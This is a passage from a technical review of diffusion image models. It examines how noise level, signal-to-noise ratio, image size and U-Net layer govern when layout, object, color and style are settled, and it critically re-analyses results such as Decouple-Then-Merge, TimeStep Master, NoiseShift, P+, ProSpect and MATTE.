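*PixelMoE* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also found specialization by noise level without giving its routers a separate timestep input. The specialization was strong in the first layers and the last one but weak in the middle, where routing depended more on the kind of object. Giving the routers the timestep directly worsened FID from 1.78 to 2.10, so a more explicit noise signal doesn't necessarily help. This evidence is less clean because the model switches from low to full resolution, and the routing changes noticeably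 at that point.

### Where extra computation helps

Li and colleagues conclude that extra passes through the middle layers help only at low noise. Using three passes below t = 500 and one above, instead of two everywhere, reduced the prediction error by 0.33% at low noise and raised it by 0.31% at high noise. These percentages alone hardly support the conclusion, but FID scores from a smaller model do. FID was 18.8 with the extra passes at low noise, 19.7 with two passes everywhere and 26.1 with the extra passes at high noise.

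Late denoising evidently benefits more from computation. This doesn't establish where the boundary between early and late denoising lies, because every two-part schedule changed at t = 500. A three-band schedule that changed at t = 400 and t = 600 performed about as well.

### Do noise levels compete for the same weights?

Training a shared network at one noise level might undo what it learned at another. Ma, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Decouple-Then-Merge*, looked for this in a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. At each timestep they computed the gradient g, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. A small training step of size η for timestep i changes the loss at timestep j by about

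−η g_i · g_j

A training step at one timestep also helps another if their gradients point in similar directions, harms it if they point in opposite directions, and makes little difference if they are at right angles. Ma and colleagues found that neighboring timesteps had similar gradients and distant ones did not. A similarity near zero means independence, although they describe the lack of similarity as conflict. Training at one timestep would directly harm another only if the similarity were negative.

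*Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (2023) had already reported that similarity declines as noise levels grow further apart. It also gave more direct evidence that sharing a model across noise levels can do harm, since a model trained on one range of noise could outperform a fully shared model on that range.

Ma and colleagues then split the timesteps into four equal ranges and trained a copy of an existing model on each for 20,000 iterations. An extra loss kept each copy's predictions close to the original's, and 30% to 40% of the timesteps it trained on came from the whole process. Finally, they merged the four copies into one network with weights

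θ_merged = θ + Σ w_i (θ_i − θ)

where θ is the original set of weights and θ_i is the set for range i. They chose the numbers w_i by trying many combinations and comparing FID. The table gives the final FID scores.

| Test | Original | Four separate copies | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.42 | 3.79 | 3.51 |
| Churches | 10.69 | 9.57 | 7.27 |
| Bedrooms | 6.46 | 5.87 | 5.84 |
| Stable Diffusion, MS-COCO captions | 13.42 | 12.78 | 13.06 |
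| Stable Diffusion, ImageNet class names | 27.62 | 26.36 | 27.23 |

Six other training schemes with the same total of 80,000 iterations reached 4.21 at best on CIFAR-10, so more training alone does not explain the gains.

### What successful merging implies

The merged network beat the original in every test. Adding the changes together should have damaged the network if the four ranges needed incompatible weights, so the specialized solutions are compatible enough to share one set. The merged network can still use t to treat noise levels differently, but its success suggests that better training of a single network could provide some of the benefit of separate denoisers.

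It's less clear why merging sometimes beat the separate copies. Ma and colleagues tuned the merging weights for FID but didn't tune the copies comparably. They also show that merging amounts to reweighting the loss across timesteps, although their derivation treats each copy's fine-tuning as a single small step. The merged network's advantage may therefore come from a well-chosen balance between noise levels.

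The copies started from the same network and stayed close to it, but networks trained separately from scratch might not merge at all. Merging also lost part of the FID gain with Stable Diffusion, keeping just over half on MS-COCO and about a third on ImageNet class names.

Ma and colleagues also found that the changes for different ranges were nearly at right angles, and they infer that the ranges involve largely independent knowledge. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

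### How many ranges help

Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TimeStep Master*, divided the noise levels without copying the whole network. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix Θ and learns a small correction:

Θ + BA

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than Θ. Zhuang and colleagues trained a separate pair, called an adapter, for each range of timesteps. The next table shows how accurately three models rendered the colors named in prompts when the adapters shared 32,000 training steps. Higher scores are better.

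| Number of ranges | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 81.8 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 82.8 |
| 8 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 82.3 |

Splitting clearly helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made little difference to the other two. Eight adapters have eight times as many parameters as one. Zhuang and colleagues tried a single adapter of that combined size, but trained it for only 4,000 steps. It scored 51.7, 46.5 and 82.4, almost matching the eight adapters on Stable Diffusion 3 despite much less training. Training it for all 32,000 steps would have made the comparison fairer.

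Adapters trained on narrow timestep ranges also miss something useful. When Zhuang and colleagues combined the eight adapters with one trained on all timesteps and trained a small router to set its strength, the color scores rose to 57.1, 54.7 and 83.5.

### Two stages, many stages or a continuum

The evidence on shared networks favors a continuum over two distinct stages. The studies from 2023 and 2024 report that gradients become less similar as the distance between noise levels grows. If there were two distinct stages, gradients should be similar throughout each stage and differ sharply across the boundary.

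The number of stages can't be inferred from the number of ranges that works best. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues improved FID by 0.40 with two ranges and 0.63 with four, and more ranges brought no clear further gain. A continuum with no distinct stages can produce the same pattern. Suppose the best value of each weight drifts steadily with t, and the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from that value. Dividing the timesteps into N equal ranges then leaves 1/N² of the extra loss from using a single range. That is 25% for two ranges, 6% for four and 2% for eight, so going beyond four gains little.

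In *FeRA*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) blend several adapters continuously, according to how the noisy latent's energy is spread across spatial frequencies. They argue that hard timestep boundaries make training unstable.

Other mixture-of-experts models divide the work less cleanly than *DyLoMo-DiT*. In *Scaling Diffusion Transformers to 16 Billion Parameters* (2024), Fei, Fan and colleagues found that use was concentrated in some experts early in generation and gradually evened out after the halfway point. In *MoECa* (2026), some experts work mainly in particular parts of denoising and others across a much wider range. *MMOE* (2026) reports that tokens seldom switch experts between neighboring steps of a 50-step generation, but the average rate of switching would be low even if every token switched once.

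The switch in *DyLoMo-DiT* is the best evidence for two stages, because it appeared in every version tested. However, its position ranged from about t = 555 to t = 601 (SNR 0.046 to 0.026), although the models had the same training images and noise schedule. The network probably divides a continuous process in two at a point that depends partly on its design, since a boundary set by the images alone should not move. Li and colleagues did not test what either group of experts contributes to the image, so their results don't show whether the switch coincides with the point where layout, objects or style are decided.

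## Signal-to-noise ratio compared with step number as the measure of time

Timesteps can be used to compare the position of the routing switch across versions of *DyLoMo-DiT* because all the versions share a noise schedule. Most studies of timing use generators with different schedules, so "t = 500" or "halfway through generation" can mean very different amounts of noise. Two models may therefore appear to settle a concept at different times when only their step numbering differs.

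### One step number, several noise levels

Converting a step number to an SNR requires knowing which timesteps the sampler visits and how much noise the schedule assigns to each. Older models define the schedule with a list of small numbers β, one per timestep. Each β is the share of the variance that one step of the forward process replaces with noise, and a_t² is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps up to t. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, β rises in a straight line. Esser and colleagues give the formula for latent diffusion, where the square root of β does so instead:

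β_t = (√β_first + (t / 999)(√β_last − √β_first))²

In Stable Diffusion's standard settings, β runs from 0.00085 to 0.012. These values give a noise level of σ = 14.6 at the last timestep, which matches SDXL's starting level mentioned earlier.

Two other common schedules have simpler formulas for the SNR. With t between 0 and 1, the cosine schedule gives 1/tan²(πt/2) and rectified flow gives ((1 − t)/t)². Stable Diffusion 3 also shifts its timesteps toward high noise, using the same formula as Wan2.2 with a shift of 3. The next table gives the SNR at three points in generation, assuming evenly spaced steps before any shift.

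| Steps completed | Ho and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Cosine | Rectified flow | Rectified flow, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0034 | 0.060 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 9 | 1 |

The shift sends t = 0.5 to

3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

so the SNR halfway through falls from 1 to 1/9. Three quarters of the steps pass before it reaches 1. For a 512-pixel picture in a model that works directly on pixels, the frequency calculation puts the finest waves above the noise at the halfway point at about 6 pixels long without the shift and 19 pixels with it. "Layout settles in the first half" is therefore a different claim for each sampler.

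Samplers with very few steps can spend an even larger share of them at high noise. *HeteroVDiff* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a video generator called DCM-Wan2.1 on a phone. The generator has a "semantic" expert for high noise and a "detail" expert that takes over at t = 978 out of 1,000. A sampler with 50 evenly spaced steps would reach that boundary after two steps. DCM-Wan2.1 uses six fixed timesteps, and three of them lie above 978, so the boundary falls halfway through the run. If t/1000 is the weight of the noise, as in Wan2.2, the SNR at the boundary is only about 0.0005.

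### What a change of schedule leaves alone

There is a theoretical reason to prefer SNR. Kingma and colleagues studied a training loss that puts an upper limit on how improbable the model finds real images. With infinitely many steps, the part of this loss that comes from denoising is

−½ ∫ SNR′(t) · E|x_0 − x̂_0|² dt

where SNR′(t) is the rate at which SNR changes with t, and E|x_0 − x̂_0|² is the average squared error of the clean-image estimate. Since SNR always falls as t increases, each SNR belongs to exactly one timestep. Substituting v = SNR(t) gives

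½ ∫ E|x_0 − x̂_0|² dv, with v running from the lowest SNR to the highest

The timestep no longer appears in this loss, so the noise schedule affects the loss only through the schedule's lowest and highest SNR. Kingma and colleagues also proved that two models with the same lowest and highest SNR generate the same distribution of images if their denoisers give the same output at every SNR once the noisy images are put on the same scale.

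Hwang, Park and Jo (2024) proved a related result about coarse and fine content in *Resolution Chromatography of Diffusion Models*. They shrink the noisy image repeatedly, halving its width each time, and calculate how quickly the clean image's share of the variance grows in each version. Two schedules give the same relative growth rates wherever their SNRs match. The paper's formulas also imply that this share grows fastest in the version whose own SNR is 1. When the full-size image has an SNR of 1/16, that version is a quarter as wide.

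Real generators depart from these conditions in two ways. First, they usually train with a different loss. The loss above gives the SNR range from 1 to 100 a hundred times the weight of the range from 0.01 to 1. With other losses, the schedule can change which noise levels the network trains on most. In rectified flow, drawing t uniformly puts 46% of the training examples between an SNR of 0.14 and 7.4, while a bell-shaped distribution tested by Esser and colleagues puts 68% there. That distribution had the best average rank of all the formulations they compared, 1.54 against 5.67 for uniform sampling.

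Second, real samplers take a limited number of steps, so the spacing of those steps affects the images. *CSFlow* (Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen, 2026) changed only the spacing of the 50 steps in PixelREPA-H, a generator that works on pixels, and improved its FID from 1.81 to 1.59. An exact sampler would have produced the same images with either spacing. CSFlow concentrates steps at the noise levels where the patterns people see best emerge. But spacing based on the loss weights of Choi and colleagues did almost as well, at 1.62, so most of the gain doesn't depend on CSFlow's model of human vision.

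Step number therefore still matters as a measure of how much computation the sampler uses at each noise level, but it often matters less than one might expect, as with the best guidance interval in EDM2. In Esser and colleagues' largest model, cutting the steps from 50 to 10 lowered the CLIP score by only 0.14%, even though step 5 of the short run corresponds to step 25 of the long one.

A more direct test would run prompt switching on one trained model with several different shifts. If SNR is the better measure, the deadline for adding glasses or snow should stay at roughly the same SNR across shifts, while the fraction of steps remaining varies.

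### Larger pictures need more noise

SNR also needs a correction for image size. Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans (2023), in *simple diffusion*, derive it by shrinking a noisy picture from 128 to 64 pixels wide, replacing each block of four pixels with its average. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so averaging barely weakens the image. The noise in the four pixels is independent, so averaging cuts its variance to a quarter. The smaller picture therefore has four times the SNR:

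SNR_64 = 4 · SNR_128

Reducing a noisy picture's width by a factor of s multiplies its SNR by s². If the width doubles, the SNR must therefore be a quarter as high for the noise to obscure large-scale content equally well.

The calculation with two possible images leads to the same rule, because doubling the width quadruples |m|². The rule also holds approximately for Biroli and colleagues' photographs of pandas and seashores, where doubling the width multiplied the variance that sets the speciation time by 3.97.

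The effect is large at common image sizes. If the noisy images from a 512-pixel model with an ordinary cosine schedule are shrunk to 64 pixels, their SNR reaches 1 after just 8% of the steps, which leaves little time for settling the layout. Hoogeboom and colleagues correct this by dividing the SNR by (512/64)² = 64 at every timestep, which moves that point back to the middle of the run. With this change and several others, mostly to the network, they got the best ImageNet results at the time among diffusion models that used no special sampling techniques. These results don't show how much the schedule contributed.

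They also found that models with shifted schedules tolerate only weak guidance, so for text-to-image generation they recommend blending a large shift with a small one. With a fixed denoiser and infinitely fine steps, guidance would depend only on SNR, so the shift would make no difference. The lower tolerance for guidance presumably comes from how the shift redistributes training or from the limited number of steps.

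Esser and colleagues reach the resolution rule by another route. Suppose that all n pixels of a picture have the same value c. Each pixel of the noisy picture is then a separate measurement of c, and averaging them gives an estimate with a standard error of

(t / (1 − t)) / √n

Requiring the same error in a picture with m pixels gives the shift formula with a shift of √(m/n), which is the ratio of the two pictures' widths. As before, a shift of s divides the SNR by s².

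Real images are not one flat color, so the researchers chose the shift by asking people to compare images 1,024 pixels wide. People strongly preferred shifts above 1.5 but saw less difference among the higher values, and the researchers settled on 3. According to the rule, a shift of 3 is correct for a schedule designed for images about 341 pixels wide. The study supports shifting toward high noise for large images, but it is too coarse to confirm the factor of four.

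### Telling the network a different noise level

*NoiseShift* (He, Haji-Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of image size in the opposite direction, using trained large-image models to make small images. At the same noise level, a small picture has lost more of its large-scale content than a large one. A network tuned for pictures 1,024 pixels wide might therefore do better on a small picture if the sampler gave it a higher noise level than the picture actually has.

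The researchers kept the sampling steps the same and changed only the noise level given to the network. To find the best value for each step, they added noise to 200 real images and had the model denoise each one by a single step under different stated noise levels. They chose the value whose result was closest to the original image with the correct, slightly lower amount of noise added. At 1,024 pixels, the best values almost matched the true noise levels. At smaller sizes, the best values were higher than the true levels, and the gap grew as the images shrank, as the rule predicts.

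The correction also improved the finished images. The table gives FID before and after it on LAION-COCO, a set of captioned web images.

| Width in pixels | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 203.2 → 170.9 | 310.4 → 276.9 | 48.0 → 47.5 |
| 256 | 159.1 → 130.8 | 256.3 → 175.1 | 26.7 → 25.8 |
| 512 | 76.5 → 75.9 | 203.6 → 174.2 | 20.1 → 19.6 |
| 768 | 55.1 → 55.1 | 45.1 → 42.1 | 19.1 → 19.0 |

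Flux-Dev gained little, perhaps because its sampler already adjusts the shift to the size of the image. For the other two models, most of the loss of quality at small image sizes remained. Stable Diffusion 3 still had an FID of 171 at 128 pixels, so a misjudged noise level explains only part of why it fails there.

The experiment also couldn't confirm the size of the correction. If the rule held exactly, the network should treat a noise weight of 0.5 as 0.67 at 512 pixels and as 0.89 at 128 pixels. But the search covered only values within about 0.11 of the true one, which excludes both. Like the other tests of the rule, the experiment measured image quality. Showing that the rule applies to concepts would require running prompt switching at two image sizes and checking whether the deadlines move by a factor of four in SNR.

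### Do rectified-flow models decide earlier?

Sammani and colleagues align their five generators by τ = t/1000 and conclude that concepts lock in earlier in rectified-flow models than in the others. We can check this by converting their deadlines to signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The conversion below is our own calculation and is not in their paper.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the result depends on what τ means. The paper's appendix lists evenly spaced timesteps (1000, 980, 960 and so on) for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, but also says that every Stable Diffusion model kept its original scheduler, which chooses the timesteps. For version 3.5, these statements contradict each other if the scheduler applies a shift of 3, as Esser et al. did for Stable Diffusion 3. He et al. do describe version 3.5's schedule as non-linear, but they call version 3's linear, which conflicts with the shift reported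 in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper.

So τ could be the actual weight of the noise, or it could be the fraction of steps remaining, which the scheduler then turns into a higher noise weight. The average deadline for a 50% chance of adding an accessory was τ = 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the β values given earlier, a² at t = 460 is 0.332, so the SNR is

0.332 / 0.668 ≈ 0.50

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the deadline was τ = 0.53. If τ is the noise weight, the SNR is

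(0.47 / 0.53)² ≈ 0.79

If τ is the fraction of steps remaining, the noise weight is 3 × 0.53 / (1 + 2 × 0.53) = 0.772, and the SNR is

(0.228 / 0.772)² ≈ 0.087

The same conversion works for SDXL, which shares the schedule of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and for the 70% deadlines.

| Model | SNR at the 50% deadline | SNR at the 70% deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SDXL | 0.69 | 0.31 |
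| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the noise weight | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the fraction of steps remaining | 0.087 | 0.042 |

A higher SNR means a later deadline. If τ is the noise weight, the published order reverses, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has the latest deadline of the three models for adding accessories. If τ is the fraction of steps remaining, the published order stands, and the SNRs at the deadlines for versions 2.1 and 3.5 differ by a factor of nearly six. The even spacing in the appendix makes the second meaning somewhat more likely, because a shifted scheduler would not produce evenly spaced noise weights. The code that assigned the labels would show which meaning is correct.

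The reversal would be weak in any case, because the deadline in Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied across concepts and scenes with a standard deviation of 0.05 in τ. If τ is the noise weight, deadlines within one standard deviation of the mean correspond to SNRs of about 0.5 to 1.2, a range that nearly reaches the average for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Sammani and colleagues found steeper curves for rectified-flow models, but this difference also looks smaller when time is measured in SNR. For accessories, the 70% and 50% deadlines are 0.09 apart in τ in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.12 apart in the other two models, so the window between them looks 25% narrower. In SNR, the window covers a factor of 2.1 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2.3 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 2.2 in SDXL, which makes it less than 10% narrower on a logarithmic scale. This holds for both meanings of τ, because the shift divides every SNR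 by 9. For this category at least, most of the extra sharpness comes from measuring time by τ instead of SNR, though seasons or styles might behave differently.

### Where a single clock breaks down

The overall SNR ignores how strong the pattern in question is. Galinska and colleagues give each spatial frequency f its own SNR, as in the earlier frequency calculation but without assuming that power falls as 1/f²:

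SNR_f = SNR · S_f

Here S_f is the average power of the training images at that frequency. A tenfold increase in the overall SNR is a tenfold increase at every frequency, so the overall SNR still puts the steps in the right order. But no single value marks the point at which the image as a whole is decided, and the amount of detail visible at a given SNR can differ between datasets because S_f depends on the images.

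The resolution rule has a similar limit. Galinska and colleagues use weights that depend on how well people see each frequency. They point out that a larger image also contains high frequencies that the smaller one couldn't represent, so for these weights, changing the resolution isn't equivalent to shifting the timesteps.

The earlier estimate for paper grain suggests that style has this problem too. Doubling the width reduces the SNR at which a fixed pattern is settled to a quarter. For random grain of the same strength per pixel, the relevant SNR is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of pixels, so doubling the width only halves it. Parts of a style would therefore shift by different amounts, and no single shift could align them all between two image sizes.

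Latent models are even harder to compare. Multiplying every latent by 2 before adding noise would make the image twice as strong relative to the noise, yet the formula a_t²/s_t² would give the same SNR. Engineers usually rescale latents to a variance near 1, which removes the simplest version of this problem but doesn't make the latents of two autoencoders equivalent.

Stable Diffusion 3, for instance, stores 16 numbers at each latent position, while earlier versions stored four. If each of the 16 carried as much evidence about an accessory as each of the original four did, |m|² would be four times as large and the accessory would settle at a quarter of the SNR. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 made pictures at their usual widths of 768 and 1,024 pixels, the resolution rule would account for another factor of 1.8. The two factors multiply to about 7, which is more than the sixfold gap in the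 comparison above. Even if τ is the fraction of steps remaining, the gap may reflect the size and format of the latents rather than rectified flow.

The link between noise and detail is also less clear in a latent. Galinska and colleagues restrict *CSFlow* to pixel models because positions in a latent may not match positions in the picture. Some autoencoders spread structure and detail across channels at similar strengths, so both may emerge at the same time.

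When Diffusion Models Decide What an Image Contains proposes, as future work, running the regeneration test on latents and checking which frequencies of the original picture come back after decoding. The recovered frequencies would reflect what the model has learned as well as what survived the noise. For example, a model that knows a particular logo could restore its fine lines from a rough shape on a shirt. According to the paper, the measurement would probably miss choices that don't belong to any one frequency, such as the breed of a dog.

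## Experiments that vary timestep and layer together in U-Net models

Most of the experiments so far change the prompt or the noise for the whole network. But a prompt enters a U-Net separately at each cross-attention layer, so when a concept can affect the image may depend on which layers receive it.

### A separate prompt for every layer and timestep

The U-Net in the first version of Stable Diffusion has 16 cross-attention layers. The way down has two layers each on image grids of 64 by 64, 32 by 32 and 16 by 16. Next comes one layer at 8 by 8, and the way back up has three each at 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64. Researchers call the layers with small grids coarse and those with large grids fine.

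Normally, the text encoder turns the prompt into one array of numbers, and every layer uses that array at every step. An experimenter can instead encode several prompts in advance and choose which one each layer uses at each timestep, without changing the trained weights. With 16 layers and 50 steps, there are 800 such choices.

The same is possible with invented words. In textual inversion, a researcher takes a few pictures of an object, such as a particular teapot, and searches for an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, that works as a new word for it. Training adjusts only the embedding, so that the frozen network removes noise from the teapot pictures as accurately as possible when the prompt contains the new word. The researcher can learn one embedding for the whole process or different ones for different layers and timesteps.

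### Varying only the layers or only the timesteps

Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, varied only the layers. In their simplest test, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they gave "green lizard" to the three layers around the middle of the U-Net and "red cube" to the other 13, and got a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, they got a green cube.

They then took 64 pairs of prompts, such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". They started with the first prompt in every layer and replaced it with the second in more and more layers, working outward from the middle, using CLIP to check which prompt the picture matched. The object changed as soon as the coarse layers had the second prompt, style changed later, and color changed only when all the layers had it. The last change switched all ten layers at 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 together, so the test doesn't show which of these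 sizes controls color.

In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) varied only the timesteps. They divided generation into ten equal stages and gave each stage its own prompt or learned embedding, which all the layers shared. Adding "yarn" to the prompt for a sphere during the first fifth of generation changed the background but not the look of the sphere, while adding it during the last fifth gave the sphere a woolen surface. They concluded that layout and color come first, then content, then material and style.

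Their examples of style are less uniform. A painting "by Picasso" lost its style when the painter's name was missing from the first half of generation. A "Monet" kept its style under the same condition, but lost its brushstrokes when the name was missing between 50% and 80% of the way through.

### Learning an embedding for every combination

With 16 layers and 1,000 timesteps, a full table would contain 16,000 embeddings. Training draws timesteps at random, so a run of 500 updates with eight examples each would visit each timestep only about four times. Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization*, therefore trained a small network, the mapper, to produce the embedding for any pair (t, ℓ):

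1. The mapper compares the pair with 160 reference pairs, made from 16 layers and 10 timesteps, which gives 160 numbers. Nearby timesteps get similar numbers, but neighboring layers do not.
2. Two ordinary network layers turn these into 128 numbers.
3. A final layer turns those into an embedding M(t, ℓ), which the researchers rescale to the length of a related word's embedding, such as that of "teapot".

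Training uses the usual noise-prediction loss and changes only the mapper's roughly 460,000 parameters.

To test whether both inputs matter, Alaluf and colleagues trained mappers without the timestep, without the layer and without either, for the same number of updates. In the example pictures, only the full mapper reproduced the fine details of the objects. They report no scores for this comparison, and it doesn't show that timestep and layer interact, because a mapper with both inputs could do better just by being more flexible. A useful control would be a mapper restricted to the form A(t) + B(ℓ), in which the timestep has the same effect at every layer. If it did as well as the full mapper, the two inputs would each matter but would not need to interact.

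The comparison with *P+* doesn't isolate the effect of the timestep either, because this version of the mapper also produced a second vector that bypasses the text encoder, and *P+* has no such vector. After 500 updates, the mapper's images were more similar to the original object than those from *P+* (CLIP similarity of 0.751 against 0.711) but matched the prompt slightly less well (0.253 against 0.260).

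The mapper does give some evidence about timing. The researchers took the 16 embeddings for a single timestep and used them throughout generation. Embeddings from t = 999 gave the right general structure and colors but missed details such as the exact pattern on a teapot. Embeddings from later in generation added more of these details, but no single timestep supplied them all.

### One picture from twelve blocks of prompts

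Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, looked for the combinations of layer and timestep that control color, style, object and layout. They count an object's posture, such as sitting or standing, as part of layout. They used the results to build a method called MATTE.

They sorted the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net into three groups: coarse (layers 6 to 9), middle (layers 3 to 5 and 10 to 13) and fine (the five layers at 64 by 64). They also split generation into four stages, covering 20%, 20%, 40% and 20% of the timesteps. This gives a grid of 12 cells, each of which can have its own prompt. The table shows their main example.

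| Layers | Stage 1 (t = 1000–800) | Stage 2 (800–600) | Stage 3 (600–200) | Stage 4 (200–0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue lizard, sitting, graffiti |
| Middle | red lizard, sitting, oil painting | red lizard, sitting, oil painting | white lizard, sitting, graffiti | white lizard, sitting, graffiti |
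| Coarse | green cow, standing | green cat, sitting | green cat, sitting | green cow, sitting |

The model produced an oil painting of a red cat, standing. Each of these four properties can be traced to particular cells:

- "Standing" appears in one cell, the coarse layers in stage 1. The other 11 cells contain "sitting".
- "Cat" appears only in the coarse layers in stages 2 and 3. The same layers had "cow" before and after, and all the other layers had "lizard" throughout.
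- "Red" and "oil painting" appear only in the middle layers in stages 1 and 2.

The losing words "lizard" and "sitting" filled 75% and 95% of the combinations of layer and timestep, respectively, but neither appears in the picture. The fine layers had the same four losing words at every timestep. In stage 4, every word in every layer was a losing word.

The grid can't separate the effects of the two stages within a winning block, because "red" was present in both. A simpler grid partly separates them. It had "red" in the middle layers and "green" in the coarse layers during stage 1, and no color word in any layer afterward. The cat was red, so stage 1 can be enough to set the color if no later prompt contradicts it.

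Another grid gave 12 of the 16 layers an empty prompt. The four coarse layers received "cat, standing" in stage 1, "cow, sitting" in stage 2 and "cow" in stage 3, and the result was a standing cow. These layers took the posture from the first prompt and the animal from a later one. In stage 1 of a third grid, the coarse layers received "red ball, on a table" and the middle layers received "blue ball, under a table". The resulting picture showed a blue ball on a table.

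From these examples, Agarwal and colleagues drew the following map.

| Attribute | Layers | Part of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Coarse | First 20% |
| Object | Coarse | 20% to 80% |
| Color | Middle | First 40% |
| Style | Middle | First 40% |
| None of the four | Fine | Any |
| None of the four | Any | Last 20% |

The finding that style is determined early agrees with the prompt-switching results of Sammani and colleagues but not with *ProSpect*. The entry for style's layers is also weakly supported, because the paper's text describes a competing style in the coarse layers but the printed grid has none there. The grid therefore can't rule out that these layers affect style, and Voynov and colleagues found that they do contribute.

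### Why neither axis separates the four attributes

Suppose someone wants to copy the layout of a picture of a red elephant but show a different object. Choosing by layer alone doesn't work, because layout and object both depend on the coarse layers. Color and style can't be separated by layer alone either, because both depend on the middle layers.

Choosing by timestep alone separates layout from most of what determines the object, but the first 20% of generation also sets color and style. A new picture that copies a reference picture's layout therefore tends to copy its color too. When Agarwal and colleagues used *ProSpect* to copy the layout of a red reference picture, they got red sunflowers.

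When timestep and layer both vary, layout and object each have their own cells in the grid, but color and style still share theirs. To separate all four attributes, the researchers had to add something to the training.

### How well the learned tokens work

MATTE learns four new words from one picture, for its color, object, style and layout. Each word appears only in the cells that the map assigns to its attribute. Training draws a random timestep and updates only the words that are active there. The loss is

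L_noise + 0.1 (|c − s|² − |c* − s|²) + 0.1 |o − o*|²

L_noise is the usual squared error in predicting the noise. The vectors c and o encode the new color and object words, c* and o* encode the correct ordinary words, and s encodes a randomly chosen style word. The last term pulls the new object word toward the object's real name. Agarwal and colleagues intend the color term to keep the new color word as far from style words as real color names are. But minimizing this term as printed would pull c toward the style words. The term would need an absolute value around the difference to do what they describe.

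They tested each new word by generating 64 pictures with it and 64 with the correct ordinary word, then comparing the two sets with CLIP. The similarity was 0.71 for color, 0.72 for object and 0.92 for style, compared with 0.62, 0.65 and 0.90 without the two extra terms.

In the main comparison with the one-axis methods, the generated images combine one attribute from a reference picture with a different one from the prompt. The table gives a CLIP score for how well the results fit, where higher is better.

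| From the picture | From the prompt | P+ | ProSpect | MATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Color | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Layout | Object | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Layout | Style | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Color | Object | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Color | Style | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Object | Style | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The gaps mostly fit the map. *P+* falls furthest behind on color with style (0.06) and layout with object (0.05), the two pairs that share layers. *ProSpect* falls furthest behind on layout with color and color with style (0.07 each), which share timesteps. Layout and style also share timesteps, but *ProSpect*'s gap for that pair is only 0.04, no larger than for pairs that overlap less.

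This is better evidence than the overall lead, but it has problems. Agarwal and colleagues had no labels for layout, so the three layout rows apparently measure only whether the color, object or style in the prompt appeared. A method that ignored the reference picture could score well on them. Agarwal and colleagues also give no margins of error. MATTE learns from the correct color and object names as well as from the picture. Its lead on color with style can't come from the map, because the map puts both attributes in the same cells.

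In a survey, 24 people preferred MATTE's pictures 74.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% for *ProSpect* and 12.2% for *P+*. This result supports the method as a whole. The researchers could have tested the map separately by training the same four words, with the same labels, in deliberately wrong cells.

### How far to trust the map

The map is based on a few example grids from one family of models, with a single picture for each combination of timestep and layer. Agarwal and colleagues report no success rates, and one picture can't show whether a combination works every time or only, say, 60% of the time.

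Conflicting prompts also show only which cell's prompt overrides the others. "Red" in the middle layers overrode "blue" in the fine layers, but "blue" might have tinted the cat if no other layer's prompt had named a color. The cell with the overriding prompt also isn't necessarily where the network stores the concept. Once a standing posture starts to form, it is present in the noisy latent, and every layer can use it at the next step. The prompt in the coarse layers may stop affecting posture after stage 1 because the latent already contains that posture.

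The cells also differ in size, because the middle group has seven layers, the coarse group four and the fine group five, and stage 3 is twice as long as the others. Color may belong to the middle group partly because that group is the largest. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the winning cell for "standing" contains only 5% of the places. The groups also don't quite follow resolution, because two of the five layers at 16 by 16 are in the middle group and three in the coarse group.

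Some results from the other studies support parts of the map. In *P+*, the image kept the first prompt's color until the second prompt was given to the layers at 32 by 32 and 64 by 64. If the 64 by 64 layers have no effect on color, the five layers at 32 by 32 must control it, and all five are in MATTE's middle group.

Alaluf and colleagues tested the effect of timing by combining two learned objects. They sent one to layers 5 to 7, to control shape, and the other to the remaining 13 layers, to control appearance. All 16 layers received the shape object until a chosen timestep, when the mixing began. When it began at t = 900, a mug took on the colorful stripes of a cat statue. When it began at t = 600, the mug kept its own white top and colors. This matches MATTE's claim that the middle layers set color in the first 40% of generation, although the evidence is again a few pictures. Alaluf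 and colleagues caution that their mapper may separate the layers less cleanly than *P+* does, because one small network produces all the embeddings.

### Larger grids since 2023

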